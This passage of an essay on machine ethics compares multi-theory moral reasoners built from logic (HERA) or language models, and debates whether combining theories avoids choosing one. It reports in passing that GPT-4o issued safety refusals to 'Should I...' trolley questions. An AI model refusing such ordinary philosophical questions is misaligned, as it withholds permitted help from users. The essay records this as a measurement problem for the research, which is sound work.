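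Without instructions to follow one theory, models mix them. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open models reason about 1,200 cases in four steps. Another language model divided 100 points among five theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps and stayed the same throughout only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers. The switching may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the leading theory often had only about a third of the points, so a small shift could change it. In the third step, the models were also told to consider several perspectives.

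In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues required six OpenAI models to use a single theory throughout, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. This drop is not necessarily evidence against using the models as modules, because the correct answers came from general moral benchmarks rather than the assigned theory. A faithful utilitarian module should sometimes disagree with those answers, just as utilitarians disagree with common sense.

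*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) also reports scores by theory, on the ETHICS benchmark. After training without human labels, Llama 3.1 70B scored 94% on the deontology questions and 82% on the utilitarian ones. Utilitarianism was the hardest category on ETHICS for every model but one of the two easiest on *MoReBench*, so a model's measured skill at utilitarian reasoning evidently depends a great deal on the test.

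None of these tests compares a model's verdict with the one its theory implies. A researcher could use HERA to help build such a test by writing a case both as a causal agency model and as a paragraph, then checking whether a language model prompted with double effect gives the same verdict as HERA's double-effect module. Philosophers would have to examine the disagreements, since HERA's modules also misrepresent their theories in places.

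### How the two designs compare

The biggest advantage of language models is that a new case needs only a paragraph of text. Some of the work this saves is still necessary when the system needs to be accurate or fast. The classifier's contextual features resemble a causal model without the causal links, and removing them reduced its accuracy more than removing the theory scores did. AMULED needs a program to turn each state into text, and five modules judging 300 steps of driving would make 1,500 judgments in a single run unless the program stored and reused them.

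HERA's modules all read the same causal model, though some need extra annotations. Language-model modules also receive the same text, but each call makes its own assumptions about what the text leaves out. The utilitarian call might assume that Mr Smith will never discover the lie, while the Kantian call assumes that he will. Their verdicts would then differ partly because they assumed different facts, and a table of verdicts would not show this. A developer could reduce the problem by having one call write a list of facts that all the theory prompts must use. Alternatively, the language model could write the causal model, which a person can correct, and HERA could produce the verdicts.

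A language model's verdict is also harder to trace to the condition that produced it than a verdict from HERA, which derives its reasons and verdicts from the same formula. In AMULED's milk task, GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right, stated that waking it would be wrong, and then chose to go right anyway. The larger GPT-4o handled the layout better. The classifier's verdicts are even harder to explain, because a position in a list of 1,920 numbers isn't a moral reason.

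An experiment in *MoReBench* shows that a model's written reasoning influences its answer. The researchers replaced the models' reasoning on 30 cases with an expert's argument for the opposite choice. The models changed their choice in 80.7% to 92.3% of trials, compared with 1.3% to 9.6% when the expert's argument supported the original choice. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. The result also shows how easily a model follows whatever argument it receives, and it can't rule out influences that the model's own reasoning doesn't mention.

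Once a HERA model is written, rewording a case doesn't change its verdict, although the modeller's choice of variables can have a similar effect. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which simple changes of wording reversed language models' moral verdicts. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally optimistic about language models, cite a 2026 finding that irrelevant emotional context can shift newer models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

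In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o rarely gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem when the question began "Should I...?", because that wording triggered safety refusals. When the question began "Is it morally permissible...?", all four OpenAI models he tested gave utilitarian answers. The two questions aren't equivalent, since an action can be permissible without being what someone should do, but a program that recorded refusals as "forbidden" would have misclassified them as deontological judgments. A module needs a separate result for refusals, and its prompt must specify whether it is asking what is permitted or required.

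Himmelreich's results concern models' default answers, and answers might be steadier when the prompt names a theory. Developers can measure how steady the answers are by wording each case ten ways without changing the facts and running every module on all ten versions. If the utilitarian module's verdict varies as much between wordings as it differs from the Kantian module's, the disagreement in the table may be due largely to wording rather than to the theories.

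## Whether comparing theories avoids choosing one

Developers of multi-theory reasoners, whether they use logical formulas or language models, hope to avoid deciding which ethical theory is right. Lindner and colleagues wanted to integrate several theories instead of picking "the right one". Their reasons were practical, such as wider acceptance, and would hold even if the machine weren't neutral. A plan that three theories permit may satisfy more people even if the developer was biased in choosing the theories.

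Kyle Bogosian went further in 2017. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, quotes his argument, which has three steps:

1. People disagree about which moral theory is correct.
2. Developers should assume that some theory is correct and admit that they don't know which.
3. They should therefore build machines that are uncertain about morality and that give some weight to the judgments of different theories.

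If this works, nobody has to win the argument about ethics before anyone builds the machine.

The second step has good support. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that ethics is difficult, that equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and that people are overconfident in general. They cite psychological research in which people who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. These are reasons not to install one theory with full confidence, but they don't show that a machine with several theories is neutral.

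Bogosian also takes a side at the start of his argument. Robinson distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement: applying a moral theory or principle (a moral solution), looking for a fair result between the people who disagree (a compromise solution), and treating their opinions as evidence about what is morally true (an epistemic solution). Bogosian's solution is epistemic. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths would reject his second step and might prefer a vote. Robinson replies that assuming there are moral truths carries no moral risk, since if there are none, no moral mistake is possible. But even if there are moral truths, one of them might be that people should settle such disagreements by compromise.

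### Where choices return

Someone has to decide which theories to include. Lindner and colleagues chose utilitarianism, double effect and the Pareto principle for their 2017 paper because the three gave different verdicts on their dilemmas. That makes sense for a demonstration, but a user could mistake the selection for a survey of moral opinion. Rautenbach and Keet suggested that users could find their own theory by elimination. A user who cares more about intentions than consequences rules out utilitarianism and egoism, and if they also don't believe in God, they rule out divine command theory. That leaves Kantianism, but only because the list has four theories.

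Leaving out a theory can also hide disagreement. In another case from Rautenbach and Keet, a smart home detects that a family's teenage daughter is smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home can inform the police, inform her parents, speak to the daughter or do nothing. They conclude that utilitarianism, Kantianism and divine command theory all favour informing the police, while egoism on the family's behalf favours informing the parents. Without egoism, the program would find no conflict. The ethics of care, which gives special importance to relationships, might well favour speaking to the daughter first.

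Adding theories makes a reasoner more neutral, but no list is complete, and a developer should leave some views out. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that their approach still works if conscientious people ignore obviously unreasonable views, such as Nazism. Excluding Nazism from a robot is a moral judgment, and a good one, so complete neutrality isn't desirable here.

The next choice is how to interpret each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, one human and one chimpanzee. Susan is certain that she should maximise total welfare, but she doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts.

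| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if only humans count | Total if both count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Both totals are utilitarian. Rautenbach and Keet's utilitarian file counts only humans, and users may not change this, so a program using it would give the whole vial to Anne. A developer could instead write a separate module for each interpretation, as HERA does with its two Kantian tests. Users can then see the disagreement, but a theory with many interpretations gets more votes unless someone decides how to divide the votes.

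The shared causal model involves more choices, because every module depends on the same utilities, intentions and descriptions of outcomes. In the three-treatment case, the utilitarian choice changed from Gamma to Alpha when Berreby and colleagues changed what counted as good. It also matters what the modeller leaves out. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, discuss a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph from the Vietnam War. They mark each consideration as favourable (+), unfavourable (−) or neutral for each option.

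| Consideration | Remove the post | Keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| It is historically important | − | + |

Keeping the post wins by two favourable marks to one. Baum and Slavkovik had also listed the fact that the woman in the photograph is still alive as morally relevant, but they left it out of this count. If her being alive favoured removal and opposed keeping the post, the options would tie at two marks each. A module can't correct such an omission, because its only information is the description.

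Running the modules again on altered descriptions gives some protection, but it only tests the versions that somebody thought to write.

Finally, a machine that acts needs a rule for resolving disagreements between theories. If the program that moderates the post permits any option with at least two favourable marks, it must keep the post. If one unfavourable mark rules out an option, the program may neither keep nor remove the post, although it has to do one or the other. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that choosing how to combine such considerations is itself a normative decision.

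Susan's case shows that a rule for combining theories can require an act that all of them forbid. If she gives each view of chimpanzees a credence of 0.5, the expected values are 50 for treating Anne, 73.5 for splitting the drug and 50 for treating Charlotte. Splitting the drug therefore maximises expected choiceworthiness, and would do so at any credence in equal value between about 2% and 96%. Yet on both views, splitting is slightly wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find it the sensible choice because each alternative risks a serious wrong, and many people would agree. But such a rule is a substantive moral position, and someone confident in either view has a reason to reject it.

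Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, suggests that the theories themselves can supply the rule for combining them. He argues that the principles for comparing and combining theories depend on their content, including their explanations of why certain things have value. This approach might keep an outsider from imposing a rule, but two theories could support different rules. The approach would also be hard to apply to HERA, whose modules contain tests of permissibility but no explanation of why those tests are right.

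HERA's double-effect module produces only a verdict of "permissible" or "forbidden", and experts disagree even about how to treat a verdict that simple. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are inclined to apply the Borda rule to such verdicts as well as to rankings, but they report that Tarsney considers the two importantly different.

### Letting stakeholders choose

A developer might reply that the people affected can choose the theories. Letting them choose works best for decisions that mainly concern one person. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block such images. Averaging the opinions of all users would override this person's choice about their own phone.

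When a decision affects several people, someone has to decide whose theory the machine will use. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it reasons on behalf of the family, but it may not if it reasons on behalf of the abusive husband. Adding more theories wouldn't protect the wife if the program applied all of them from her husband's standpoint.

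People might also switch theories to get the answer they want. Rautenbach and Keet recommend making it hard to change a theory once a machine is using it. This discourages manipulation, but it also hinders people who have sincerely changed their minds.

Researchers could also learn the theories from the public. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) proposes a statistical model that represents a society's moral differences as a small number of classes, each with its own preferences. These classes would reflect how people judge, which a philosopher's list of theories may not. Researchers would still have to choose which questions to ask, and the model could merge a minority view into a larger class.

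Baum and Slavkovik argue that consulting people moves the moral choices into the design of the consultation. Someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to measure their views and which procedure combines them. Even unanimous approval may not be enough, since people can endorse every value in a model and still get a smart home that won't evacuate them from a fire. The best argument for letting stakeholders choose is that people may have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, and that argument doesn't depend on the procedure being neutral.

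### Uncertainty about the rule for uncertainty

Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right may also not know how to handle that uncertainty. Robinson gives the example of a disagreement over requiring seatbelts, which some people support because it saves lives and others oppose because it restricts freedom. A machine could settle this by a vote. But people may also disagree about whether to vote or to treat everyone's opinions as evidence. The machine could assign a credence to each method and choose the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This might lead back to a vote and a compromise, such as a small fine for not wearing a seatbelt. Someone could then question the use of expected choiceworthiness. Robinson says the machine will have to start with some method, however many levels there are.

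The philosopher Brian Weatherson used this regress to argue against any special rule for moral uncertainty, and Elizabeth Harman raised a similar objection. Without such a rule, people ought to do what the correct moral theory requires, even if they don't know which theory that is. A developer would then have to install the correct theory, and so would face the original problem again.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but it might. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't. Choosing the foie gras seems inappropriate even if animal welfare turns out not to matter, which suggests there are standards for acting under moral uncertainty.

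Weatherson also objected that good people care about things like helping others and keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetishism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a person can care about both. In any case, the objection is about people's motives, so it doesn't help in choosing a resolution rule for a program.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also deny that the regress has to go on forever. A person may be able to doubt the rule at any given level, but it doesn't follow that anyone can doubt the rules at every level at once. Similarly, any ticket might win a lottery with one prize, but they can't all win. Human minds are also limited, and few people can even understand a question about the fourth level. They sketch this procedure:

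1. If you aren't uncertain about your moral theory, follow it.
2. If you are, but aren't uncertain about a rule for handling that uncertainty, follow the rule.
3. If you are uncertain about that rule too, move up a level, and continue until you reach something you aren't uncertain about.

A person who has never considered a rule does not count as uncertain about it. The procedure also applies to people who doubt it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this because the same is true of every principle, even "Deal with moral uncertainty in whatever way you see fit".

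In a program, the regress ends at the last rule the developer wrote, so the program won't reason forever. But it applies that rule without evaluating it only because nobody programmed an alternative. The regress is therefore a serious objection to the claim of neutrality, but not to building the machine.

In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) counts this higher-level uncertainty among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite Sepielli's earlier work for the idea that the question is one of rationality, meaning what makes sense given a person's own beliefs and preferences. If so, two people might reasonably use different rules. But a machine's beliefs and preferences come from its developers or users, so a developer or user would still have to choose its rule.

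In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, which is to follow only the theory in which one has the most credence. This can be reckless. If Susan's credence that chimpanzees count equally is 51%, she gives all of the drug to Charlotte and lets Anne die. If it is 49%, she gives it all to Anne and lets Charlotte die. A multi-theory reasoner with this rule would run every module and then act on only one. People can doubt this rule too, and Gustafsson later argued against it.

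Robinson proposes minimising moral risk, which depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. This is useful for comparing particular designs. For example, a vote based on people's Amazon purchases would probably be a riskier guide to healthcare policy than the considered views of moral philosophers. But Robinson acknowledges that someone who is nearly certain of one theory may think that hedging between theories is riskier than following it. People would therefore have to agree about the theories to some extent before they could agree about the risk.

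### A teaching tool, an adviser and an agent

How far the neutrality claim holds depends on what the machine is for. A tool for teaching or reflection doesn't need a rule for resolving conflicts between theories, so its developers can leave the choice to the user. They still decide which theories to include and how to encode them, but a student can question these decisions, change the utilities and see what happens. Lindner and colleagues worry that people may expect different moral decisions from robots than from humans, which would make existing theories a doubtful guide for robots. This worry matters less if the robot only discusses what humans should do.

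An adviser that flags disagreement also leaves the decision to a person. Rautenbach and Keet's format works this way within a single theory. If a believer's rules against lying and killing conflict, as when a murderer asks where the believer's mother is, the program reports that it can't reach a decision.

But an adviser also needs a rule for when to alert the user. Suppose it does so only if no option passes every module. In the boat case, do-no-harm is the only one of HERA's utilitarian, Pareto, double-effect and do-no-harm modules whose verdict on the throw depends on the definition of cause. The adviser would therefore alert the user under Halpern's definition but not under the but-for test. Most users would never know that the choice of definition determined whether they were alerted. The adviser could always show the full verdict table and name the theories it leaves out, although people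 tend to ignore warnings that appear every time.

The claim of neutrality fails for a machine that has to act. A robot that does nothing whenever its modules disagree would let the trolley kill the five people. Baum and Slavkovik list options for a machine whose modules forbid every action, such as choosing the least objectionable one, asking a person or postponing the decision, and they treat the choice among these options as a moral one. Waiting for advice does little harm when a robot is considering whether to lie to Mr Smith, but the trolley case leaves no time for it.

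A machine that acts may still be safer with several theories than with one. Robinson imagines a machine that pursues the greatest total well-being by making the world's population as large as possible. A machine that also gave weight to other moral views would be less likely to do this. However, Robinson warns that errors in how such a machine weighs evidence and risk could also be catastrophic.

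### Reasoning without a complete theory

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, proposes doing without ethical theories. She argues that training a machine with moral rewards commits its developers to consequentialism, because rewards measure outcomes, while filtering its actions through rules commits them to deontology. People often avoid both commitments. For example, someone who sees a person drowning recognises a reason to help without first choosing a theory.

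Her test case is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, or they may have fallen into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot works as follows:

1. It checks for morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. Default rules, which allow exceptions, turn these facts into obligations. If someone is in the water, the robot should rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it should not push them off.
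3. If it can't meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one it follows.
4. Separate parts of the program carry out the obligations. One can block forbidden movements, while a trained neural network performs rescues.
5. A "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, gives feedback when the robot acts wrongly. The robot then adds a rule or changes its priorities.

In Dargasz's first experiments, the robot learned its reasons from this feedback and acted on them.

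This design does make fewer commitments in easy cases. Almost every moral theory supports rescuing a drowning person when nobody else is at risk, so the judge doesn't have to decide which theory is right. People who disagree about theories can often agree about particular cases. The judge can also correct one rule without changing the others.

The theories also matter when someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person. Dargasz writes that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another. Many people would disagree. Suppose the person it pushes is certain to drown, and each death counts −1 and each survival +1. HERA's do-no-harm module would forbid the push because it causes a death, and the double-effect module would forbid it because the good and bad effects add up to zero. The utilitarian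 and Pareto modules would permit both pushing and waiting. No HERA module would require the push, but the robot's priority order does.

A fixed order also leaves out how many people are in the water and how likely a collision is. Dargasz notes that such factors affect people's intuitions and suggests that future work could base priorities on expected outcomes. That would again raise the question of how to weigh outcomes against duties.

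In the prototype, the judge is another program with its own rules, so whoever wrote those rules supplied the moral view. A group of stakeholders acting as the judge would need a way to settle their own disagreements, and would face the problems of voting and ranking again. The reason-based design lets people make these choices one case at a time and revise them later, which is an advantage over installing a complete theory at the start. A multi-theory reasoner could help the judge with the hard cases. For example, before teaching the robot to put rescue first, the judge could run the bridge case through HERA and see that two of its modules forbid the push.
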